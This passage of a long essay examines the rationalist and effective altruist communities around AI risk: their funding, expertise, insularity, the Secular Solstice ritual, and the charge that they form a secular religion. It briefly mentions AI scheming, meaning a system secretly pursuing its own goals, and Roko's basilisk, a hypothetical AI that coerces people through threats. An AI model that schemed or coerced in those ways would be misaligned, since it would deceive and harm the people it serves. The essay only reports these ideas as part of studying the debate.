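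The movement's main funder changed its mind about whose expertise on AI risk mattered. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had founded in 2000. Karnofsky agreed that an unfriendly AI would be an existential risk. But he knew little about AI research, so he looked to people who should know more, and few of them endorsed the institute. He reasoned that if its staff had rare insight, they should have been able to turn it into impressive achievements or affiliations.

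By 2015 Open Philanthropy had reversed this judgement after what it called a shallow investigation, which consisted of informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already publicly raised the alarm. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had also influenced Karnofsky. He concluded that no academic or other field had the relevant expertise on risks from advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. Open Philanthropy later gave $14 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

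Before the reversal, AI researchers' silence had counted against MIRI, but afterwards it mattered little because they were no longer seen as the relevant experts. There was a good case for this, since knowing how to train an image classifier does not qualify someone to predict the behaviour of a system far more capable than any that exists. But Open Philanthropy had consulted people who were already worried, and then paid to create the expertise it had found missing. It had partly selected the experts who emerged, so their later agreement with it is weaker evidence that it was right.

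Members disagreed about the turn to AI. One researcher at Open Philanthropy thought the leadership had lost touch with the rest of the movement. A graduate student at first thought the arguments for AI safety conflicted with what he knew about machine learning, but population ethics changed his mind. A fellow at Bostrom's institute in Oxford hoped this was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". Taillandier and colleagues conclude that the movement's priorities changed through struggles between competing moral and economic expectations, rather than through a simple progression from bednets to AI.

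Their interviews are therefore evidence against the view that everyone in the community believes the same thing and nobody has doubts. But admitting uncertainty did not necessarily make people more cautious. When little is known about a subject and few people work on it, effective altruists may think an extra dollar could achieve a great deal, and so treat their ignorance as a reason to invest.

### How well the description fits

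Of Haas's criteria, shared notions of validity fit these communities best. Members expect one another to state explicit probabilities, and they accept careful argument about events for which no data exist yet. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that these standards separate them from many machine-learning researchers. According to the paper, researchers with more conservative standards of evidence do not treat literal extinction as a real possibility, even if they give a probability for it in a survey.

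Members also share the aim of preventing a catastrophe, although they differ on whether future generations are the main reason. Their causal beliefs are less uniform. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with specialists about how a disaster might happen and what would prevent it, found a more divided field than outsiders may infer. The description can still apply, because earlier epistemic communities also had factions. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American community behind nuclear arms control was a collection of factions with common rivals. The community also clearly has a policy enterprise. By late 2025 Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In Haas's account, appointments like this make a community's influence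 permanent.

Members of an epistemic community, unlike those of an interest group, should also be willing to change their views when the evidence changes. *From Paperclips to Bombs* offers a partial test of this. It covers 884 LessWrong posts from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A computer program compared each post with example sentences about abstract risks, such as a superintelligence pursuing the wrong goal, and tangible ones, such as criminals using chatbots to write malicious software. After the release, attention moved towards tangible risks. Most contributors wrote about both kinds, so the site had not simply split into camps. Human coders checked the program on only 40 posts, but the result suggests that members do respond to events. It does not show that they would abandon a central belief, since they could take up the new risks without giving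 up the old ones.

Recognised expertise is the most troublesome criterion. A group can qualify without scientific credentials: Haas said that members need not be natural scientists, and Cross's *Rethinking Epistemic Communities* (2013) criticises the assumption that only scientists and technicians can form such communities. But somebody outside the group has to recognise its members' competence. One of Taillandier and colleagues' interviewees conceded that the movement's leading advocates had no professional background in the causes they championed, but thought that they had largely made up for it. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics regarded the people worried about existential risk as "very fringe".

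Recognition has since grown quickly. Safety is now a popular subject in computer science departments, and applications to the MATS training programme rose about twentyfold in three years. It is less clear what others recognise these researchers as experts in. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", a loose idea that lets several communities work together without agreeing on what it means. For some policymakers it covers discrimination and faulty products, and for others mass casualties. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that the simple view that the field includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk.

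A vague boundary makes it easy to carry authority from one question to another. Others can check how well people find dangerous behaviour in existing models, but nobody, including those who do this well, has a track record in estimating the chance of human extinction. On Haas's definition, the community's claim to be an epistemic community is therefore strong for the testing of AI systems and much weaker for long-range forecasts of catastrophe. Funding may also affect whose expertise is recognised. An interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of experts in AI safety and ethics, said that a conference meant for both fields still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

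### The charge of insularity

The philosopher David Thorstad, who writes a blog critical of effective altruism, argues that money distorts research even when funders have no wish to silence anyone. Funders pay for institutes at Oxford and Cambridge and prizes at major conferences, which make a subject look more authoritative. They also pay for research posts, which draw scholars to topics they might not otherwise have chosen. And they tend to reward work they find convincing, so published opinions drift towards theirs. Thorstad also objects that much of the movement's work appears on forums or in reports commissioned by foundations, where no anonymous expert can reject it. Writers cite one another's posts, which can create a false impression of consensus. Although anyone may post, readers give far more credit to a few celebrities, including Yudkowsky, who has made some bold and inaccurate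 predictions.

Celia Ford makes a similar case in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder. Ford observes that the Bay Area's close personal ties extend into the AI companies. Krueger had asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy. As an example of the resulting harm, the essay cites mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of an AI model do. Researchers in the older field of language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods.

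Another of Ford's examples concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Some researchers compared work on this to experiments in the 1970s in which scientists claimed to have taught language to apes. They feared that a tight-knit group who already expected dangerous AI would read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They wanted stricter evidence because they took the risk seriously.

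Defenders reply that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Peer review in machine learning is also in poor condition, with overworked reviewers handing papers to chatbots. Mainstream researchers, too, now read most important work as preprints. Readers of Transformer added that the criticism was several years out of date. They wrote that training organisations recruit outside the old communities and that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference. Britain's AI Security Institute has funded academics. One reader doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison.

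The point about conferences is the strongest of these, because it means outsiders who could have rejected a paper have read it. Advertising for recruits on LinkedIn brings in new people, but they may learn the same assumptions from the same courses. However, conference reviewers mainly judge whether an experiment supports its stated result. They rarely have to assess the larger argument that made the experiment seem worth doing, which is where Thorstad's criticism is strongest.

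Insularity can hide danger as well as exaggerate it, for example when a company's review process is closed. A former OpenAI researcher told Ford that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

In July 2026 Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed eight rules for the field. Researchers would:

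- register their hypotheses in advance and release code and data, unless doing so would be dangerous;
- report failures, funding and conflicts of interest;
- match the strength of each claim to the evidence;
- commission at least one independent and hostile replication of any major safety claim;
- maintain their data and models so that others can use them;
- publish critiques alongside the original paper;
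- keep an up-to-date register of what they do not know;
- label speculation as speculation.

Navaie also examined ten alignment papers as a pilot. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, which is consistent with what Taillandier and colleagues heard in interviews. Four reported worst-case or adversarial tests. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. One person coded the papers, and with so small a sample, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Replication is also uncommon in mainstream AI research, but its absence does more harm in safety research, where the claim is often that a system will *not* do something. A team's own successful tests are weak evidence for such a claim. The replications Navaie wants would be most useful if they came from people neither trained by the same programmes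 nor paid by the same foundation.

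## Ritual and meaning in members' own terms

Besides debating ideas and finding jobs through these communities, some members sing together in midwinter, pledge part of their income to charity, meditate, and grieve over what they expect AI to do. Ritual, moral seriousness and supernatural belief often go together in a church, but a person can have one without the others. Someone can sing about the stars without believing in anything supernatural, or give a tenth of their salary to charity without ever attending a ceremony.

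### The Secular Solstice

The rationalists' main ritual began in a New York flat in December 2011. According to Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* (2025), Raymond Arnold, a web developer who had left Catholicism for humanism, gathered 19 friends to try out a new winter holiday. Arnold loved Christmas Eve with his family, when more than twenty people sang carols and told stories for hours. But he did not believe the carols and wanted equally beautiful songs about things he thought were true. The friends sang comic songs about the monsters of H. P. Lovecraft, a horror writer whose fictional universe is indifferent to humans, and read from Yudkowsky's Sequences.

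The ceremony moves from light into darkness and back. The Secular Solstice website's guide for organisers suggests about two hours, three-quarters of it music. It starts with cheerful songs, then grows sombre as the organisers put out the candles until only one is left. Someone tells a personal story of hardship that ends with a reason to keep trying. On the first night, by the website's account, the group then put out the last candle and sat together in the dark. Finally, everyone relights the lamps and sings about the future.

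Screwtape's *Secular Solstice Roundup 2026*, a listing of this winter's events, describes a typical ceremony. The opening celebrates inventions such as electric heaters, grocery shops and light bulbs. The dark middle is about disease, hunger, cold and the newer dangers that science has created. The closing songs are about what humanity could still achieve.

Outsiders sometimes read the symbols differently. Tara Isabella Burton attended the New York Solstice in 2018 and wrote about it in *Rational Magic* (2023), an essay in The New Atlantis. Burton took the dying candles to represent the snuffing out of superstitions. For the organisers, they represent suffering and danger, and the return of the light matters as much as its loss. *'Hacking the good' from religion at a secular solstice*, a Religion News Service report on the same evening, describes about 100 people turning to face each point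 of the compass and calling out "I am here". One of them said of the previous year's event, "we were a group of strangers. Afterwards, we were a community."

The New York event grew from 20 people to 50 and then 150 in its first three years. Arnold wrote in *State of the Solstice 2014* that he could by then attend a Bay Area Solstice that somebody else had organised. Groups now hold Solstices in Britain, Canada and Russia. *Creating My Own Winter Solstice Celebration* describes combining the ceremony with the Māori festival of Matariki in New Zealand, where June is midwinter.

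Arnold hoped that atheists and sceptics in general would adopt the holiday, but he admits that it has remained largely a rationalist one. Its tone may be part of the reason. In one parody of the New York event, the bandleader tells people to turn to their neighbours and call them awesome, and Arnold tells them that everyone they love will die screaming. In *State of the Solstice*, Arnold called the parody exaggerated but accurate.

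### Why rationalists would want a ritual

Arnold argued that ritual can bring a person's emotions into line with what they have already concluded. Most people, he reasoned, feel more for one orphan whose smile they can see than for a million starving strangers, even if they know that the million matter more. People in the distant future are harder still to care about. Arnold found that studying rationality had made him better at identifying good solutions but had not made him feel their importance.

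Arnold says creating the first Solstice helped him give existential risk the weight he thought it deserved. But he had spent several weeks preparing, and he doubted that his guests had changed in the same way. His account is therefore better evidence for the value of writing a ritual than of attending one.

Arnold also warned that ritual strengthens any idea it carries, true or false. He was uneasy about his choice to include a song praising the Singularity, the point at which superintelligent machines would transform the world. One guest said singing it felt like worship. His safeguards included a rule that organisers must review every part of the ceremony each year and change at least one part they had never changed before. He tells newcomers to decide beforehand, in daylight and with a clear head, whether they accept the ideas.

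Some LessWrong readers still disliked the plan. One cringed at the idea of earnest rationalists inventing ceremonies, said this might be a British reaction, and suggested a party instead. Another predicted that if the community ever abandoned one of its core ideas, some members would insist on keeping the song about it for tradition's sake. Organisers have since corrected several lyrics, including a false claim that the Church tortured Galileo, though it would be much harder to give up a favourite song whose whole message turned out to be wrong.

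Arnold replies that people take a greater risk by spending all year among friends who repeat the same beliefs. This may be true, but most people at a Solstice also spend the year among such friends, and the songs reinforce what those friends already say.

### The "last Solstice"

As members grew more afraid of AI, the promise of returning light became harder to keep. Arnold wrote in *Future Proofing Solstice* that he had worried since 2022 whether the ceremony could help people face extinction in a healthy way. By then he thought catastrophe more likely than not.

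Solstice organisers chose different themes. Anna Tchetchetkine, who works in policy at Google, led a Bay Area Solstice in 2023 about whether humanity would survive. Ozy Brennan's in 2024 was about the everyday lives of people who do not expect to shape the future. After each event, some of the people most worried about AI said it had not been for them.

Arnold took over the Solstice again in December 2025, when nearly 500 people filled a theatre in Berkeley. The guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The audience began by singing Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life". The chandeliers dimmed a little with each darker piece. One speaker described having a dead friend's body frozen in the hope of revival. Then Arnold sat on the edge of the stage and said, his voice breaking, that he didn't think "we're gonna make it" and that this could be the last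 Solstice.

The songs that followed were more defiant, and the lights slowly rose. Robert Miles, an AI safety researcher with a popular YouTube channel, read an adaptation of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on living under the threat of nuclear war. In Miles's version, AI replaces the bomb, and people should be working, singing and playing with children when it comes. Yudkowsky stood up in the audience and said, "Going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue." The evening ended with "Five Thousand Years", in which people leave Earth and wave goodbye to a dying sun.

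In *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025), Arnold guessed that fewer than a quarter of those present shared his pessimism. He had invited people he expected to dislike the programme to three rehearsals, and offered a refund to anyone who left feeling worse. Some people walked out halfway through, before the hopeful part. According to Arnold's account of the feedback, reported by Religion News Service, a small minority felt alienated or annoyed, while many others found the evening moving or even healing. Arnold thinks a Solstice should confront extinction this directly once, but that doing so every year would be a bad mistake.

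One person who stayed away told Arnold that rationalist culture is fixated on pessimism and rewards people for being sad in public. Arnold took the point seriously. He thinks members were right to react early to Covid, but that many were still too cautious a year later. He had also wanted his programme to include someone who thought the danger was high and had chosen not to work on it, but he could not find the right speaker.

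The strongest internal criticism comes from *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, in which Jeffrey Heninger, who works at an AI safety office, wrote that speakers at the 2023 event had raised people's fear of AI by treating the danger as common knowledge instead of arguing for it. Heninger guessed that the median person in the room put the chance of AI catastrophe at 25 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent among AI researchers and 0.5 per cent among forecasters. Arnold said in 2025 that he was not asking anyone to adopt his view. But he also describes the ceremony as somewhat hypnotic, and a founder close to tears in front of 500 people can change minds without meaning to.

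### Texts, promises and practices

The Sequences give members shared phrases and stories. Arnold thinks many readers came to them because Yudkowsky presented the ideas through parables and litanies, which move people in a way that logic alone often does not. At the first Solstice, the group repeated the Litany of Tarski, applying it to a darker possibility each time. Its speakers declare that they want to believe a thing if it is true and disbelieve it if it is false. One reader liked most of the plan but said that reading the Sequences aloud made them sound like a sacred text. Reciting the litany does at least commit the speaker to changing their mind, though Arnold warned that it is useless to anyone who doesn't consider both possibilities.

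For many effective altruists, the nearest equivalent is the Giving What We Can pledge, a serious moral commitment made with very little ceremony. Nobody enforces it, but signers usually let the organisation publish their names, and some add a small orange diamond to their names online. A public promise makes it more embarrassing to stop giving and shows other people that ordinary earners make the pledge.

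Others look for meaning in meditation and similar practices. A LessWrong commenter described a New Year's Eve spent around a fire, chanting each Sanskrit mantra 108 times. The commenter enjoyed half an hour with an empty mind but got little out of throwing symbolic spices into the flames.

Postrationalists, who came through the rationalist community or its neighbours, have gone further and turned towards intuition, ritual or spirituality. Burton profiles one under the name Vogel, a pastor's son who lost his Christian faith, ran a rationalist reading group and now wears bracelets representing the ravens of the Norse god Odin. Others practise Vajrayana Buddhism, read Tarot cards or do "shadow work", a partly psychological, partly spiritual form of self-examination. Tyler Alterman, a former director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Burton that rationalists had dismissed intuition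 as "woo" when it was a powerful way of finding the truth.

Most postrationalists have not adopted a creed. Burton observes that they care about what a practice does for them and largely ignore whether its claims are true. Leah Libresco Sargeant, a Catholic who used to work at the Center for Applied Rationality, says they try religion the way one might try a recreational drug. Burton's interviews show why some people became postrationalists, but not how many did. The LessWrong census is little help either, because postrationalists mostly gather on Twitter and in private chats.

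### Guilt and dread

Singer's argument about the drowning child has no obvious stopping point, since the next pound could always help somebody else. A pledge to give a tenth sets one, so donors who have kept it can spend money on themselves without working out how many bednets it would have bought. People who have devoted their careers to the cause have no such limit, because they could always work another hour. Nate Soares, who has led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long series of blog posts on how to replace guilt with other reasons for acting, which suggests he thought the problem was common.

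Alterman describes years of self-denial in which he put aside friendship and creative work because he thought clear thinking and saving lives required it. He judged potential friends by how useful they would be as allies against existential risk, and changed his mind only after severe depression and a stress-related illness left him unable to work. Another former senior employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Burton that his time there was the most exciting of his career, but that the movement made people less vibrant as they tried to fit into "a slightly soulless bureaucracy of good-doing". Both men had left, and Burton was writing about disillusionment, so their accounts may be more negative than those of people who stayed.

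People who fear AI describe grief more often. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Little Echo* (2025) in tears after the Berkeley Solstice. He has a happy family and wants only more time, yet almost every day he goes back to his computer to follow AI news. He says that if he ignored it, everything else would turn to ash in his mouth. He thinks humanity will probably lose, but a line from an old football advertisement, "I believe that we will win," keeps running through his head.

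A ceremony can at least make such people less lonely. Amanda Luce had worried that a Solstice about AI would exclude newcomers, but she left feeling seen. It is less clear whether a ceremony makes them healthier. One reader told Arnold that there may be no healthy way to believe the world is about to end, just as there is no healthy way to be in a car crash. Another replied that people throughout history had faced the likely death of everyone around them.

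### Members who believe in God

Some members of these communities are religious, and Christians and Jews have formed their own groups, including Effective Altruism for Christians and EA for Jews. MacAskill's definition of effective altruism makes no claim about God, so believers can accept it without giving up their religious beliefs. Both religions also have a long tradition of giving away a tenth of one's income, so a believer may see the pledge as a new way to meet an old obligation. These members already have a faith, and they use effective altruism to decide where to give.

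The Solstice is harder for religious members. Heninger is a Christian who attends church every week and lives in a rationalist group house. He enjoyed some of the songs but objected to the recurring digs at religion. In "Brighter Than Today", for instance, a woman invents fire and her religious community tries to silence her. He also thought the organisers should acknowledge how much they had borrowed from American Protestant services.

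A Solstice regular answered that the conflict went deeper than a few lyrics. The ceremony's central message is that nothing guarantees humanity's survival. Christianity, in this commenter's view, teaches that everything will be all right and that God can stop an AI researcher's mistake from killing everyone. Heninger's choice of work is evidence against that last claim. Another commenter called the rejection of faith an unofficial test for full membership. Heninger said he would love to see the whole community accept the Gospel, but asked the organisers only to drop the unnecessary insults and credit a few Christians, such as the Quakers of Pennsylvania, for their part in moral progress.

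## The claim that they are a secular religion

The Solstice regular who answered Heninger saw Christianity and the ceremony as rivals, because they disagree about whether anything guarantees humanity's survival. Many outside critics go further and call rationalism, longtermism or the race to build advanced AI a secular religion, meaning a movement without gods that does for its members what a religion does. Some also call it millenarian, meaning that it expects an imminent, total transformation of the world, for salvation or ruin. Calling a movement a secular religion can be a neutral description, but critics often do it to suggest that people hold these beliefs for comfort or belonging, and that nobody else needs to take the arguments seriously.

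### Three definitions of religion

Scholars disagree about what a religion is, so whether these communities count as religions depends on the definition. The nineteenth-century anthropologist Edward Tylor required belief in spiritual beings, and by that test the communities are plainly not religions. Most rationalists are atheists or agnostics, and those who expect a superintelligence expect it to be a machine built by engineers.

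The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* explains that later scholars widened the test to include belief in an impersonal cosmic order, such as karma or the Dao, because it would otherwise exclude forms of Buddhism that have no gods. Rationalists who think the universe is indifferent to human values do not believe in such an order either. The anthropologist Melford Spiro kept the test of belief in superhuman beings but applied it separately to doctrines and to the people who hold them. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Concept of Religion*, he thought that Theravada Buddhism was not a religion but that Theravada Buddhists were religious, because they typically deal with superhuman beings that do not appear in the official teaching. Similarly, a rationalist could revere an imagined superintelligence without encouragement from the Sequences.

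In 1912 the sociologist Émile Durkheim defined religion without reference to beliefs, as any system of practices that unites people into a single moral community. Berkeley's rationalists, with their group houses, shared texts and Secular Solstice, come close to fitting this definition, but it does not fit an effective altruist who pays for bednets by direct debit and has never met another. Even the Berkeley community is deeply divided. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (May 2026), the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan describes regularly going to parties where about half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. Both halves still come, which gives some support to Durkheim's description.

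The theologian Paul Tillich held that a person's religion is whatever concern dominates and organises their values. By this definition, Tyler Alterman, who once judged potential friends by how useful they would be against existential risk, had a religion, and so does someone who lives for money or their country. Writers using definitions like Durkheim's and Tillich's have found religion in capitalism, nationalism, Marxism and celebrity fandom. If the word covers all of these, calling longtermism a religion does little to show whether it is true.

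Other scholars no longer look for one defining feature of religion. They treat it as a family resemblance concept, meaning that religions share overlapping features but need not all have any one of them. Typical features might include gods, prayer, ritual, revered texts, a demanding moral code, an afterlife and an account of how the world ends. The most committed rationalists have rituals, much-quoted texts, a strict code and an account of the end. They have no gods or prayers, and the nearest thing they have to an afterlife is the hope among some of them that doctors will one day revive their frozen bodies. On this approach, these rationalists are a borderline case, while casual readers of LessWrong hardly fit the concept.

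### The critics' argument

Most critics are less interested in definitions than in an argument about faith, which has four steps:

1. A coming superintelligence plays the part of a god, because it would know and control far more than any human.
2. Extinction and utopia take the place of damnation and paradise.
3. Nobody can test claims about either.
4. People who are convinced of them must therefore be relying on faith.

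The first two steps are older than LessWrong. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, uses the name "Apocalyptic AI" for the belief that computers will soon become transcendently intelligent and people will upload their minds into machines. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he found this belief throughout public discussion of robotics. It owed much to popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In Geraci's account, such writers promise a perfected world and new bodies, as Jewish and Christian apocalypses did, but give evolution or technology the role of God. The rationalists inherited this picture of the future but became much more afraid of it than Moravec and Kurzweil, who were mostly hopeful.

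Crockford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, uses the term "technological millenarianism" for beliefs that technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of the human race. CenSAMM, a centre that studies apocalyptic movements, adds that such movements see technology as a form of salvation, the answer to every human problem. That view of technology fits people who expect a well-designed superintelligence to end disease and death, but it fits less well those who simply want companies to stop building one.

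The anthropologist Beth Singler followed discussions on LessWrong without taking part and attended a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain, where about 60 people discussed using technology to abolish suffering and talked of Earth as disposable. Singler treats the conference as an example of existential hope and the forum as one of existential despair, and argues that both express anxiety about the present. This explains why hopeful and fearful stories about the future appeal to people, but the stories could still be true, since people can also be anxious about things that are going to happen.

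Émile Torres has made the argument more aggressively. Torres left evangelical Christianity, became a transhumanist and later turned against the movement. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, which Torres published in Current Affairs in 2021, describes longtermism as akin to a secular religion that worships "future value". Jaan Tallinn had said that getting AI right would make all the other risks much more manageable, and Torres took this as an almost literal deus ex machina, the god who arrives at the end of a play to resolve the plot. Torres also compared the Singularity to the Rapture, in which some Christians expect Jesus to carry believers up to heaven, and accused longtermists of punishing dissent. Three colleagues had withdrawn from joint work with Torres, reportedly under pressure from longtermists. Such pressure would be a serious fault, but political parties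 and academic schools also pressure dissenters.

By 2026 Torres was applying the argument to seven movements grouped under the acronym TESCREAL, and to accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most restraints on it. Torres told Religion News Service that the quarrel between accelerationists and "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may well cause human extinction, was a "clash of eschatologies" (religious beliefs about the end of the world) within a single faith. Torres has also said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole" after evangelicalism. This is good evidence about Torres's own case, but most rationalists did not follow the same path.

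Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, looks at technology culture as a whole in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. He begins with Way of the Future, a church that Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered with the US tax authorities for the worship of a godhead based on AI. Levandowski closed it in 2021 and gave its remaining money, more than $172,000, to a civil rights fund. In 2023 he announced a revival and claimed a couple of thousand followers. Epstein also describes Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who regards the resurrection of the dead and the Singularity as the same thing. Both men's beliefs would meet Tylor's definition of religion, but neither man is typical of LessWrong.

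Epstein's example from LessWrong is Roko's basilisk. A user called Roko imagined a future AI whose goal is to do good, and therefore to exist as soon as possible. To make people hurry, it tortures anyone who heard about it and did not help to build it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea, saying that it had psychologically harmed some readers. Epstein calls this "AI hell" and presents the basilisk's believers as a larger and more influential community than Levandowski's church. But Epstein does not estimate how many people believed in it, and a thought experiment can upset readers who do not want to worship anything. The basilisk does show that people with no religious faith can come to fear something very like damnation.

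### Whether the likeness matters

The historian Thomas Moynihan is arguably fair to both sides. Torres's 2021 essay borrowed a phrase about a "secularised doctrine of salvation" from Moynihan's book on the history of human extinction. *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan's essay in the magazine Noema, draws further parallels, some more exact than the Rapture. Late medieval theologians worried about a God whose power had no limits, even moral ones. They distinguished what God could do from what God had chosen to do, much as AI researchers distinguish an unaligned superintelligence from an aligned one. The Brethren of the Free Spirit, a medieval sect, thought that becoming divine meant throwing off every moral restraint, and Moynihan calls them the "spiritual accelerationists of their day".

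However, Moynihan denies that such echoes mean the danger is not real. A belief's origins do not settle whether it is true. Someone who feared AI only because they grew up hearing sermons about the last judgement could still be right that it is dangerous.

The comparison can also be made against too many groups to discredit any one of them. Opponents of climate policy call climate scientists fanatics, conservatives say similar things about progressive politics, and Torres applies the argument to accelerationists as well as to their opponents. The two sides in the AI dispute want opposite policies, so calling both religious cannot show which policy is better. The label may also group together people whose beliefs are too different. Brennan concedes some kinship between the two sides, remarking that "the thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran", but objects that the investor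 Marc Andreessen, a leading techno-optimist, expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it to kill everyone or make people immortal.

Moynihan argues that the moral order of the universe finally triumphs in a religious apocalypse, whereas extinction ends that order and the physical universe carries on without anyone to care. This difference weakens the second step of the critics' argument. Damnation punishes the guilty, but an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who had warned about it, and they do not expect anyone to rescue them.

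The religious history may still show where people are likely to go wrong. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress was only a secular form of the Christian hope for the end of time. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea, which grew as people waited for an apocalypse that never came. But Christianity had taught Europeans to expect history to have a purpose and a conclusion, and they stretched the idea of progress to meet that expectation. Moynihan suspects something similar in the hope that an aligned superintelligence will settle every disagreement and lock in the best possible future. He now thinks his own book overreached in the same way.

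This criticism is more useful than the general charge of faith because it applies to some beliefs more than others. It applies less to the claim that companies may lose control of a powerful system, which fills no gap left by Christianity. The claim that humanity has a duty to spread consciousness through the universe looks much more like an answer to an old religious question, so it deserves more suspicion.

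### "An argument based on faith"

In August 2025, Cade Metz described Lighthaven, the rationalists' campus in Berkeley, as a "temple" with stained-glass windows and a building named after Thomas Bayes. His New York Times article, *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (Metz, 2025), also called rationalists' worries about AI "near-religious". In an audio commentary, he said that many people in Silicon Valley expected AI to match the human brain soon, although there was no hard evidence that it would, and he called this "an argument based on faith".

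Eight days later Zack Davis, a writer who has also criticised the rationalists, interviewed Metz on the record. Davis, who posts as ZMD, published the transcript as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. He told Metz that an uncertain argument about probabilities is different from a leap of faith, and that Metz could have called the rationalists mistaken, self-deluding or dishonest, or quoted experts who disagreed with them. Metz replied that nobody knew how to get from current AI to a machine that could destroy humanity, that members of the community used stronger language than he had, and that his job was to put this plainly for ordinary readers.

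Davis cited a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, was doubling every seven months. He also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology who left Google in 2023 to speak about its risks. Hinton has put his own impression of the existential threat above 50 per cent, a view he did not get from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Metz answered that trends can slow or stop, that METR had also found AI slowing programmers down, and that many of Hinton's students disagreed with him.

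Metz's replies were fair, but he was responding to evidence, which he would not have had to do if the rationalists had been relying on faith. METR's study of programmers also supports Davis's case, because a group that publishes results its admirers may dislike is testing its beliefs. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the trend did not stop soon after the interview. Metz was right that longer tasks do not by themselves lead to extinction, and that claim needs a further argument about whether people could control such systems.

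One reader of the transcript thought the two men meant different things by the same words. Many rationalists have a low opinion of religion, so to them "near-religious" means unsupported by evidence. A religious person might take it to mean that the concern is morally demanding, shared by a community and about the end of the world, all of which is roughly true. But this does not defend the phrase "based on faith", which comes straight after a statement that hard evidence is lacking.

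Metz had better support for his point about the language people use, at least among those building AI. The blog post *Building a machine God* (2026) quotes an article he wrote the following May, in which the head of an AI testing company says that people talk without irony of building a "machine God". Jeremy Nixon compares AI to the Second Coming. He co-founded a San Francisco house where many early AI researchers met, and he runs a start-up that is trying to automate the creation of AI. His enthusiasm is evidence of religious feeling among people building AI, but it would horrify many people at Lighthaven.

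### Which claims can be tested

The third step of the critics' argument is that nobody can test these claims, which is true of only some of the claims. *Longtermism Seems Like A Religion*, a blog post that drew replies from defenders of longtermism, lists five similarities and puts untestable claims first. One example is the belief that humanity will last for billions of years if it avoids catastrophe soon. But these communities also make claims that can be tested much sooner.

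| Claim | When events can test it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within 30 years (Vernor Vinge, 1993) | 2023 | The date passed without a superhuman intelligence |
| The length of tasks AI can do doubles about every seven months | With each new model | Leading models often finish day-long software tasks |
| The scenario in *AI 2027* | As its dates arrive | The year in its title has not begun |
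| There is a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century (Toby Ord) | Never conclusively, since survival is also the likelier outcome on this estimate | None |
| Humanity may last for billions of years | Not on any useful timescale | None |

*Technological Singularity as Idea* (2025) counts Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, as wrong about the date. But Vinge's wording is loose enough that a determined supporter could argue the "technological means" did exist in 2023, as chips and language models that people had not yet developed far enough. Forecasters can avoid this problem by stating in advance what they would count as failure. *AI 2027* is better in this respect, because it describes events in enough detail for readers to compare them with what happens.

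Critics can still ask what happens after a forecast fails. If forecasters postponed the dates in such a scenario by a few years, a critic would see a prophet making excuses, while a Bayesian would see someone updating on evidence. An outsider could not tell the two apart after one postponement but could after several, because someone who is really updating should sometimes move a date earlier, and should become less confident if the forecasts keep missing in the same direction.

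Other sceptics point to the long record of false alarms. *The AI Apocalypse*, from the Social Science Research Council, sets AI doom beside a list of dates that people have predicted for the apocalypse. The list is a good reason to distrust anyone who predicts a specific date, but a poor way to estimate the risk from a new technology, because nobody could have compiled it if one of the predictions had come true. As a reader of *Longtermism Seems Like A Religion* replied, many species have gone extinct, and they form an equally relevant list.

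The untestable claims matter much more to longtermism than to AI safety. Someone can fear losing control of AI within 20 years without believing anything about the next billions of years. *Longtermism Seems Like A Religion* accepts this, and would support enormous spending on any credible existential risk even if humanity had only another 75 years. The critic and the longtermists could therefore agree on much of the spending, even though they disagree about the value of the distant future.

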